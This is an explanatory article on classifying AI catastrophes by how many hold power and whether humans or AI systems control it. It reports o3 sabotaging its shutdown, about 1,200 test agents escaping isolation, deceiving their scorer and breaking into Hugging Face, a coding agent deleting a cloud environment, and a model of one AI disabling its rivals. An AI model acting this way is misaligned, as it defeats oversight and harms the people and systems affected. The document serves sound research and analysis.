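# Classifying AI catastrophes by how many hold power and whether humans or AI systems are in control

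## What is being classified, and the terms needed

Typologies of AI catastrophe sort the ways advanced AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many classify them by whether power ends up with one actor or many, and whether humans or AI systems hold it. Philosophers, AI researchers and forum writers have built such schemes because "AI catastrophe" covers events that have little in common beyond the technology.

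Suppose the general staff of a large country runs its weapons, logistics and surveillance on AI systems that do exactly what their commanders tell them. Coups have always depended on many soldiers, clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse, but these commanders need almost nobody else. They arrest the government in one night. The same systems then watch the population and outfight foreign rivals, so nobody is ever able to remove the commanders.

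Suppose instead that companies hand their decisions to AI managers because companies with human managers react too slowly and lose customers. The AI-run firms sell more to one another and less to people, whose wages have shrunk. Land, electricity and water go to the highest bidders, which are seldom people. No one seizes power or plans this outcome, and a competitor would replace any firm that changed course alone.

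More obedient AI would make the generals stronger. Spreading AI among many owners might have stopped the generals, but in the economy of competing firms it would not help people and might speed up their decline. Anyone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore has to know which kind they mean.

### Which outcomes count

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The wording has changed little since, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from Cambridge University Press, uses Bostrom's later version and notes that it covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias as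 well as extinction. According to the same review, the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition but generally refers to serious damage to human well-being, whether or not humanity could recover.

There are two reasons not to simply say "extinction". Hilary Greaves gives one in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. The second reason, which matters more for AI, is that nearly everyone may survive a catastrophe, as in the story of the generals.

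The definition depends heavily on permanence. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. By that standard, the coup is an existential catastrophe only if the generals' rule extends to everyone able to challenge it and never ends. Bostrom thought technology might make such rule permanent, because advanced surveillance or mind control could make a world government immune to revolt. The same standard applies to the economy of AI-run firms, which is not an existential catastrophe if voters can still reverse the fall in wages after twenty bad years.

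### Capability, alignment and decisive advantage

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users want it to, and misaligned if it pursues goals they did not want. Bostrom's early illustration of misalignment is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

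Alignment in this sense is always alignment with somebody. The generals' systems are perfectly aligned, but the people they are aligned with are the problem. The managers of the competing firms could also be aligned, each earning the profit its owners asked for, while their combined decisions harm everybody. So the division between aligned and misaligned AI does not match the division between safety and catastrophe, which is one reason writers on the subject wanted further distinctions.

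One of these is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, separates two steps in Bostrom's argument. A project must first gain such an advantage and then use it to take charge of the world. The second step does not follow automatically, and Bostrom expected a superintelligence to take it more readily than a human group would.

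There is no clear historical example of a decisive advantage. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Joshua Fox proposed the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when the United States might have been able to dominate the world by attacking Soviet cities but chose not to. Another reader doubted that it could have, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace found Fox's case plausible but added that any small group inside the American project would have struggled to dominate the world that way. So a country may hold a decisive advantage that none of the people who built it can use for themselves.

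The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed how probable such a lead is in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which seemed conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a team wouldn't need half of the world economy to win, only enough power to defeat the main armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The arithmetic seems right for a team of that size, but the result depends heavily on the starting budget. A team with a hundred times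 the budget would need a hundredth of the jump, if the rest of the world stood still.

Grace also pointed out that all the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than all of humanity without anyone holding a decisive advantage, because different parties would be running the copies for different ends. The most capable system is therefore not necessarily the most powerful actor, so a typology of power has to count actors.

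### Singletons, and worlds without one

Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the extreme case of concentrated power a "singleton" and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

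Bostrom's term "singleton" is much broader than "AI dictator", which is how people often read it. His 2006 note gives examples that include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that no one could thwart it, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton may contain a huge variety of groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. It may even lack a government in the usual sense. Bostrom would also count a world where all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or where one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere. Calling these last two cases an "agency" stretches the word a long way, so the number of powers one counts depends on what one is prepared to call a single actor.

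The concept of a singleton leaves open who rules and whether they rule well. Bostrom listed problems that a singleton could solve and a divided world perhaps could not: arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality after one group gains a technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that push civilisation in a direction nobody wants. But a singleton could also be bad, and it would have no neighbours to limit the harm. When one state adopts ruinous policies today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and their success can inspire reform. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he offered this as an opinion, based partly on extrapolating the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms to states and beyond.

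A world that heads towards a single dominant power is unipolar, and one in which several independent actors hold decisive power is multipolar. The terms come from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two centres of power, according to the EA Forum's entry on polarity. Writers on AI mostly drop "bipolar" and use "multipolar" for any number of powers above one, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*. A decisive strategic advantage can lead to a unipolar world, but so can a treaty that merges states into a world republic, even if none of them could conquer the rest.

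Later sources use these terms differently. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, a definition that also fits the present. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?*, a textbook page, defines an AI singleton as an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. This term specifies both how many hold power (one) and what holds it (an AI). Bostrom's original term specifies only the number, and typologies that classify scenarios by both number and identity need to keep the two separate.

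### Three tests for a typology

A typology sorts cases into cells by stated criteria. People who work on AI risk want one to check a list of dangers for gaps, assign probabilities without counting the same event twice, and match each danger with something that might prevent it. Those uses suggest three tests: the cells should not overlap, together they should cover all the cases, and cases in different cells should differ in cause or remedy, because otherwise sorting them would not affect what anyone does.

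Bostrom's own early classification makes a good trial, because it sorts by outcome and ignores who holds power. Bostrom distinguished four classes in 2002:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never develops into what Bostrom called posthumanity, a far more capable successor state.
- Shrieks: humanity gets there, but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
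- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

The scheme has an overlap problem with AI. A badly programmed superintelligence appears among the bangs, where it annihilates humankind, and among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. This is defensible because extinction and a warped future are different outcomes, but a reader who wants to know how much risk comes from misaligned AI has to combine entries from both classes. Bostrom also gave every class an entry for "something unforeseen". This is honest and completes the list, but it doesn't identify a risk that anyone could plan against.

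The third test reveals the most. Bostrom's "shrieks" include both a flawed superintelligence and a repressive world regime, which he thought a small group could found if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The two outcomes may look alike, but they need different remedies. A reliable method for giving an AI system the goals its makers intend would remove the first danger, but it would also give the small group exactly what it needs. Sorting by who is in control separates the two cases.

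In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the scheme around technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the maximum feasible. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. Bostrom added the last class "for completeness". These classes work like a series of yes-or-no questions, so they overlap less and leave fewer gaps than the earlier ones. However, "humanity" here means intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Bostrom's example of a flawed future is unconscious machines replacing biological minds. An AI system that kills every human and goes on to master all technology would therefore seem to belong under flawed maturity rather than human extinction, where most readers would look for it.

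Bostrom pointed out another problem with the revised scheme. The facts alone can establish whether extinction or stagnation has happened, but calling a mature civilisation "flawed" requires a judgement about what is valuable, and people disagree about that. The class also groups very different futures. It includes one in which humanity splinters into competing factions and can never reunite, for which Bostrom's answer would be global coordination. It would also include one in which a single coordinated power pursues worthless ends, where more coordination would not help.

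Dividing that class by the number of powers matters for policy. The AI Safety Book describes a similar present-day trade-off, in which open and widely available AI raises the risk of misuse by members of the public, while tight control by a small group raises the risk of misuse by that group. A measure that reduces one risk can increase the other, so a planner has good reason to classify them separately.

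### From the singleton to the four cells

The two questions developed separately. Bostrom had already used "singleton" in an appendix to the 2002 paper, as part of an argument about the dangers of having many powers, so the idea of a multipolar catastrophe is as old as the vocabulary for it. He argued that digital minds will evolve quickly because they can copy and modify themselves quickly. Those that spend resources on anything unproductive, including most of what people enjoy, will lose ground to those that do not. One society could tax the pure competitors and protect the rest, but societies that declined to do so would outcompete it. Only a world with a single agent at the top could reliably escape this, so he thought that without a singleton, evolution might gradually eliminate what we value.

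*Superintelligence* focused attention on the case in which one AI project pulls ahead of the world and its system takes over. The book has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, but for some years people mostly took "AI catastrophe" to mean a single AI system taking over. Christiano in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, described scenarios in which many AI systems, spread through the economy, end human control without any one of them conquering the rest.

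From 2023 on, forum writers combined the number of powers and whether humans or AI are in control into a grid of four cells: one human-led power, one AI power, many human-led powers, and many AI powers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied parts of the grid that earlier work had covered in little detail. Some, including Tom Davidson and colleagues, studied how a small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else. Others, including Jan Kulveit and colleagues, studied gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

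## How many hold power: ways of counting and a model of the outcome

Writers who ask whether power will end up with one actor or many count at least four things. Some count AI systems. Others count sets of goals, so a thousand copies of one program pursuing the same goal count as one actor. Scholars of international relations count states, and people who study the industry count the companies or projects that build the most advanced systems.

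Counting states already gives a different result from counting companies. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one between two superpowers and one among around five companies, though the number of companies could be as low as two or as high as a dozen. If one American company pulled far ahead of the others, the race between companies would end while the race between states continued. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity. That is reasonable in a study of how China might react to an American lead, but it leaves out a coup by generals with obedient AI systems, which would change who rules a country without changing the number of countries.

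In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI system exists. They call this the polarity problem. They count only AI systems, not humans, because they expect such systems to shape the future more or less alone. Their scheme therefore has no obvious place for a dictator served by ten thousand obedient AI systems, although most people would call that world unipolar.

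### Counting things that can be copied

AI systems are harder to count than people or states. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model, send out a cluster of small models and work with the software that runs the home. Three months later the FBI calls because something in this chain has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which system was responsible, or even how many actors there were. The original agent and its copies could be one actor or eighteen, and the small models might be actors or just tools of the others.

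Arbel and his co-authors separate two tasks in assigning legal liability for what AI systems do. "Thin" identification links each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into units that each have a stable, coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent.

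By this test, two copies of a program may be one actor or two, depending partly on whether their goals are "indexical", meaning that an agent's goal is met only if that agent achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Copies with indexical goals could be rivals even if they are otherwise identical.

Evidence on how current systems behave is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt included a sentence saying that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence for this inference is suggestive but weak, since the extra sentence may have just made the shutdown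 more prominent.

Counting is difficult for several other reasons. Systems from different companies can work together as smoothly as copies of one model. An agent may have its model, instructions and memory replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original is left, and some agents exist for only a few minutes. The most serious problem for predicting polarity is that researchers cannot yet read a system's goals from its internal workings. They have to infer its goals from behaviour, and two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

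Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution, a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold property and act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have good reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, because they could lose the company's money and computing power if they chose badly. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt, so over time each surviving company should roughly correspond to one agent. The proposal suggests that a practical way to count powers is to count pools of resources under common control. However, it relies on courts that can seize assets, and such courts may not exist in a takeover.

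### About 1,200 agents from one developer

The counts can differ widely, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was putting tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in less than a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

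There was one developer, at least two different models, and about 1,200 running agents. The number of distinct goals is harder to establish.

Some of the evidence points to a single actor. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks and shared the aim of deceiving the program that scored them. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

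Other evidence points to many actors. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another's work but still sometimes came into conflict. The investigators reported that at least one agent refused to take part. Another kept using its unauthorised access but declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems, citing ethical risks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

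The 1,200 agents seem closer to a coalition than to a single actor. Their self-sacrifice looks like the best evidence for a single actor, because it resembles the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. But the agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little budget left and sometimes applied heavy pressure. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose. Agents that cared only about the common result wouldn't have needed that argument. If a coalition like this took over a country or the world, it would matter a great deal whether it held together afterwards, because what looked like a takeover by a single AI power might leave many powers behind.

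### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid most of these difficulties by assuming two rival AI systems. In their model, the first system to become powerful aims to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second aims to protect itself. The outcome depends on which finishes first.

"Takeoff" here means the period that begins when an AI system comes into existence. It ends when the system is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

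- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts, and in the simple model it is the same for both systems.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first system then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second system needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.

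Suppose the first takeoff starts on day 0. The first system can attack on day TT + AT at the earliest. The second system starts LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The attack comes first, and the outcome is unipolar, if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

TT appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT.

For example, if an attack takes 20 days, a defence 12 days and the lag is 10 days, the attacker wins by two days. With a lag of 5 days, the defender finishes three days early and both systems survive. The defender has to be faster than the attacker by more than the lag, so the model favours the attacker.

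Nobody knows the actual values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with uncertain ones. The simpler way is to consider only which of the three times is longest. There are six possible orderings, ignoring exact ties. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the attack comes before the second system has finished its takeoff. If the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, the defence comes too late even without any lag. The outcome is unipolar in both cases, which together cover four of the six orderings. The last column of the table gives their example, for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

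| Ordering, longest first | Outcome | Example probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LT > AT > DT | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| LT > DT > AT | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| DT > AT > LT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| DT > LT > AT | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| AT > LT > DT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| AT > DT > LT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, because the last two orderings can also produce one. For example, if the attack time is 10 days, the lag 6 days and the defence time 5 days, the attack time is the longest of the three, but the attacker still wins because the lag and defence time total 11 days. The probability of a multipolar outcome is therefore at most 0.08.

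The figure of 0.92 follows from assuming a long lag, but the model makes a unipolar outcome more likely than not even without that assumption. Someone who knows nothing about the three times might treat each as equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the same maximum, independently of the others. The attack time is then the longest in a third of cases, and in half of those it is still shorter than the other two combined, so the attacker wins in five cases out of six. This 83% is the baseline for judging any high probability from the model, since it assumes no knowledge of the three times.

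The second method assigns a probability distribution to each time. In one of the paper's examples, all three times are normally distributed. The lag (LT) has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time (AT) a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time (DT) a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is unipolar if LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. If the three times are independent, this quantity has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a variance of 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so its standard deviation is about 4.36. Zero is then about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003, which matches the paper's figure.

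The same model gives at least 0.92 for one set of guesses and 0.003 for another. The second result also depends on how much uncertainty the guesses allow for. If all three standard deviations triple and the means stay the same, the probability rises to about 0.18. Nobody has measured the time it takes one superintelligence to disable another, and standard deviations of a tenth of the mean seem far too narrow.

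Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give some reasons for their guesses. They expect much of the conflict between AI systems to be cyber warfare, where research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, so the defender will not have repaired the one the attacker found. As investment grows, defenders may find and repair nearly all the flaws, and the advantage can shift to them. The lag should be short if many projects are close together and long if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps. From this they argue provisionally that either the lag or the defence time is likely to exceed the attack time. The argument about cyber warfare seems to fit early, poorly resourced systems better than superintelligences, which would presumably invest a lot.

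### When the first system has a choice

In the simple model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let it decide by weighing the possible results. Let V be the value it places on attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, N the value of not attacking, and p its estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed. It attacks if

pV + (1 − p)F > N.

If V is 100, N is 40 and F is 0, the leader attacks when p is above 0.4. If failure is no worse than staying peaceful, so that F is also 40, any chance of success is enough. The paper concludes that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and that the second system will almost always defend itself, because being disabled is much worse than wasting effort on a defence.

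Attacks also become less attractive when systems are unsure who is ahead or when there are more rivals. A system that doesn't know its position has to allow for being behind. If it is behind, it can win by attacking only if AT + LT < DT, so the lag makes winning harder, and the leader may strike first. With more rivals, a leader seeking sole power has to defeat all of them and may have to divide its resources between the attacks. If it had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all ten would be about 35%. Independence is doubtful, though, because rivals that run similar software may share the same flaws.

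Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the two systems do not negotiate. Scholars of war usually expect rational opponents to prefer a bargain to a destructive fight, but the political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that bargaining can fail when the sides hide information or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions hold here. The leader could accept the weaker system's concessions and attack anyway. They grant that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

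Conquest could also fail when the leader is a country that depends on its AI system to carry it out. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that the system might be unwilling to help its host country disempower others, and calls this a strong antidote to a decisive advantage. Whether it works depends on who can change the system's instructions or retrain it.

### How takeoff speed comes back in

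It would be a mistake to conclude from the cancelled TT that the speed of takeoff does not matter. TT cancels because the model gives both systems the same takeoff time. If the times differ, the condition becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT of the second system − TT of the first).

A follower that copies the leader's methods and takes off 30 days faster in effect reduces its lag by 30 days. The opposite can happen if aligning a system slows it down, and a careful project in second place would then fall further behind.

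Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a different reason why takeoff matters. Suppose that takeoff lasts a year and one project is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months and fast for the last three, once the system passes what Bostrom calls the crossover and drives most of its own improvement. When the leader becomes strongly superintelligent, the follower is still three months away from the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. In the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because a finished defence always holds, however capable the attacker is.

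That is hard to believe when the capabilities are so unequal, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss replacing the all-or-nothing rule with a probability. One formula from the economics of conflict gives the leader's chance of winning as C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power the leader and its rival use in the conflict, and m is how much an advantage counts. A leader that uses four times as much as its rival wins with a probability of 0.8 if m is 1 and 0.94 if m is 2. If relative strength affects the outcome, the shape of the takeoff does too, as they acknowledge.

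Speed also changes how much a given lag between projects matters. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a lead can become decisive even in a "soft" takeoff, where progress accelerates without a sudden jump. If AI speeds up research so much that one year brings as much progress as a century does today, a project one year ahead might in effect be a hundred years ahead. The opposing argument is that everything else may speed up too, including spying, imitation and the movement of staff between companies. A one-year lead would then be as hard to obtain as a hundred-year lead is now.

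The model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose an attack takes 200 days, a defence takes 80 and the lag is 90. The defender is ready after 170 days, so the outcome is multipolar. Now suppose AI makes both attack and defence ten times faster, cutting them to 20 and 8 days. If the lag is still 90 days, the attacker wins easily. If the lag also becomes ten times shorter, the defender is ready after 17 days and the outcome is multipolar again. The outcome stays multipolar only if the lag falls below 12 days.

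The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. The spread of ideas depends on human institutions, which AI is unlikely to speed up as much as it speeds up AI research. Faster progress should therefore make a unipolar outcome more likely, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Evidence on the size of the lead

Economists and lawyers have studied leads among AI companies for a different reason, the fear of monopoly. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, because training a leading model is extremely expensive while answering one more question with it costs very little.

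Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that followers can catch up cheaply. (Goldstein also helped devise the Lag-Attack-Defense model.) They estimate that several developers of freely available models are about six months behind the leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure does too.

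They give two reasons for the low cost of following. First, training costs halve about every eight months, according to estimates they cite. That alone would save a follower only about 40% over six months, so much of the saving has to come from the second reason. Doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation, so a slightly worse model can be far cheaper. They also doubt that popular companies will pull ahead by collecting more user data, because developers now improve their models mostly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

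This is good evidence against a permanent monopoly in the market for AI models, but much weaker evidence against a decisive lead. With a lag of six months, the Lag-Attack-Defense model gives a multipolar outcome only if an attack takes at least six months longer than a defence. A lead of that length may hardly matter to customers, but it could be more than enough for an attacker that needs a few weeks. The relevant lag may be shorter, though, because the model uses the gap between first and second place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in two or three years, so the gap between the leaders is probably well under six months.

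Market share is also a poor measure of power in general. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1% of it as profit. None has market power in the economist's sense, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful.

### Nuclear weapons, countermeasures and spies

Even a large technical lead may not let one state dominate others that have nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose claim LawAI discusses, expects that superintelligent systems could remove this obstacle by finding an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI is unsure, because arsenals might prove quite resistant. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats a sudden "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system as a real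 possibility.

Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy all of its opponent's weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The opponent can respond to either threat by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys, hiding weapons in more places and finding ways to deliver them without missiles. Fearon also names limits that intelligence does not remove. No system can predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. A new weapon still needs factories and trained crews, and thousands of people have to change what they do.

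His best point is that even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. This matters in the decision rule above because the penalty for failure is so large. If winning is worth 100, restraint 40 and the loss of several cities −10,000, the leader should attack only if it is more than 99% sure of success, so a state that is very likely to win could still be deterred.

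Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less reassured. They say that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. Fearon would answer that policy becomes impossible to discuss if people may assume any ability that physics allows. But he admits he has no reply to an AI system that could brainwash the people who control the weapons.

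Fearon's claim is also narrower than a defense of multipolarity. He argues that a nuclear-armed state can avoid invasion, citing North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. North Korea's government is secure, but it has little say in how the world develops. If one country's AI-driven economy grew to a hundred times the size of all the others, nuclear weapons might protect the other countries from invasion but leave them with no influence on anything important. Whether that world has one power or many depends on how much a state has to lose before it stops counting as a power. IAPS would call China "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party lost power or if China were no longer a great power, but adds that there is no discrete threshold.

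Nuclear deterrence also works between states, so it does not stop an AI system or a small group from taking over a state from within. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents. If his argument is right, one country is less likely to conquer the rest, but who would run the remaining countries is still an open question.

Espionage could shorten a lead more directly. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, theft reduces the lag, though a thief with too few chips to run the stolen system would gain less. Theft also raises the counting problem again. If one state steals another's most advanced model, both have the technology and the balance between them may be safe, but they are running copies of the same system. If those copies share a goal that neither government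 intended, there are two powers when counted by state but only one when counted by goal.

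## Who is in control: humans, AI systems or mixtures of both

Whether people or AI systems run the powers in a world is a separate question from how many powers there are, and the answer depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often don't explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and success through luck, such as winning the lottery.

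Most other definitions concern control of the AI systems themselves, such as whether people can constrain a system or switch it off. Chin and colleagues focus more on whether people can still get what they care about. A society might keep every AI system under control and still lose control of its food supply.

On this view, anything that can set goals can be in control, including a person, a company, a state or a loose community of researchers. An AI system qualifies if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. It does not have to be conscious, just as a company can pursue profit without having feelings.

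### What control requires

Chin and colleagues give four requirements, which they often illustrate with a delivery company:

- Goal setting: the company must be able to choose attainable goals and replace those that fail. If bad weather closes a road, it needs to be free to send the parcels another way.
- A working control loop: the company must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A false traffic report, a drunk driver and a broken brake each disrupt a different part of the loop.
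- Requisite variety: the company needs enough capacity to cope with whatever its surroundings produce. A firm that can handle one complaint may fail when a thousand arrive together. The term comes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby.
- Goal alignment: the drivers' goals must fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver may dislike the company's plans or spend every evening learning the guitar, but must not steal the parcels.

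These requirements can conflict. Strict rules keep the drivers in line with the company but leave them fewer ways to deal with a surprise.

Whether humans are in control also depends on which humans and which decisions the question is about. A driver who steals the truck has set a goal and achieved it, so the driver is in control and the company is not. A shepherd with a good dog controls the herd without controlling each sheep. Similarly, people could set a country's broad aims while AI systems make nearly all the smaller decisions.

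People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. AI makes fake evidence cheap to produce, but it is still expensive for courts to check, so enough of it could leave them unable to establish what happened, even though no AI system would be running them. Chin and colleagues also describe how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rewrote the environment of one of the company's cloud services, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon temporarily lost control of the service, but Kiro did not take it over. Many organisations could lose control at once in this way, because three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025.

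In some catastrophes, nobody may be in control at the level that matters, and a typology whose only options are humans and AI systems would not cover these cases.

One weakness of the definition is that people can still count as in control if they learn to want less. Suppose AI rulers permit very little and their subjects come to want only what is permitted. The subjects then set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues can partly answer this, because they count it as a loss of control when AI steers people towards goals that conflict with their own higher ones. But there is no such conflict if people's higher goals also shrink to fit what the rulers permit.

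### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at what people can do, regardless of what they want. Bales distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things oneself, and uses this distinction to identify three forms of disempowerment.

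Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their good. AI systems that controlled armies and factories and forced people to work for them would dominate humanity. Some philosophers hold that the ability to do this is domination, even if the systems never use it.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives. If AI systems took nearly all available resources, people might be unable to get food and shelter, even if no system ever gave them an order.

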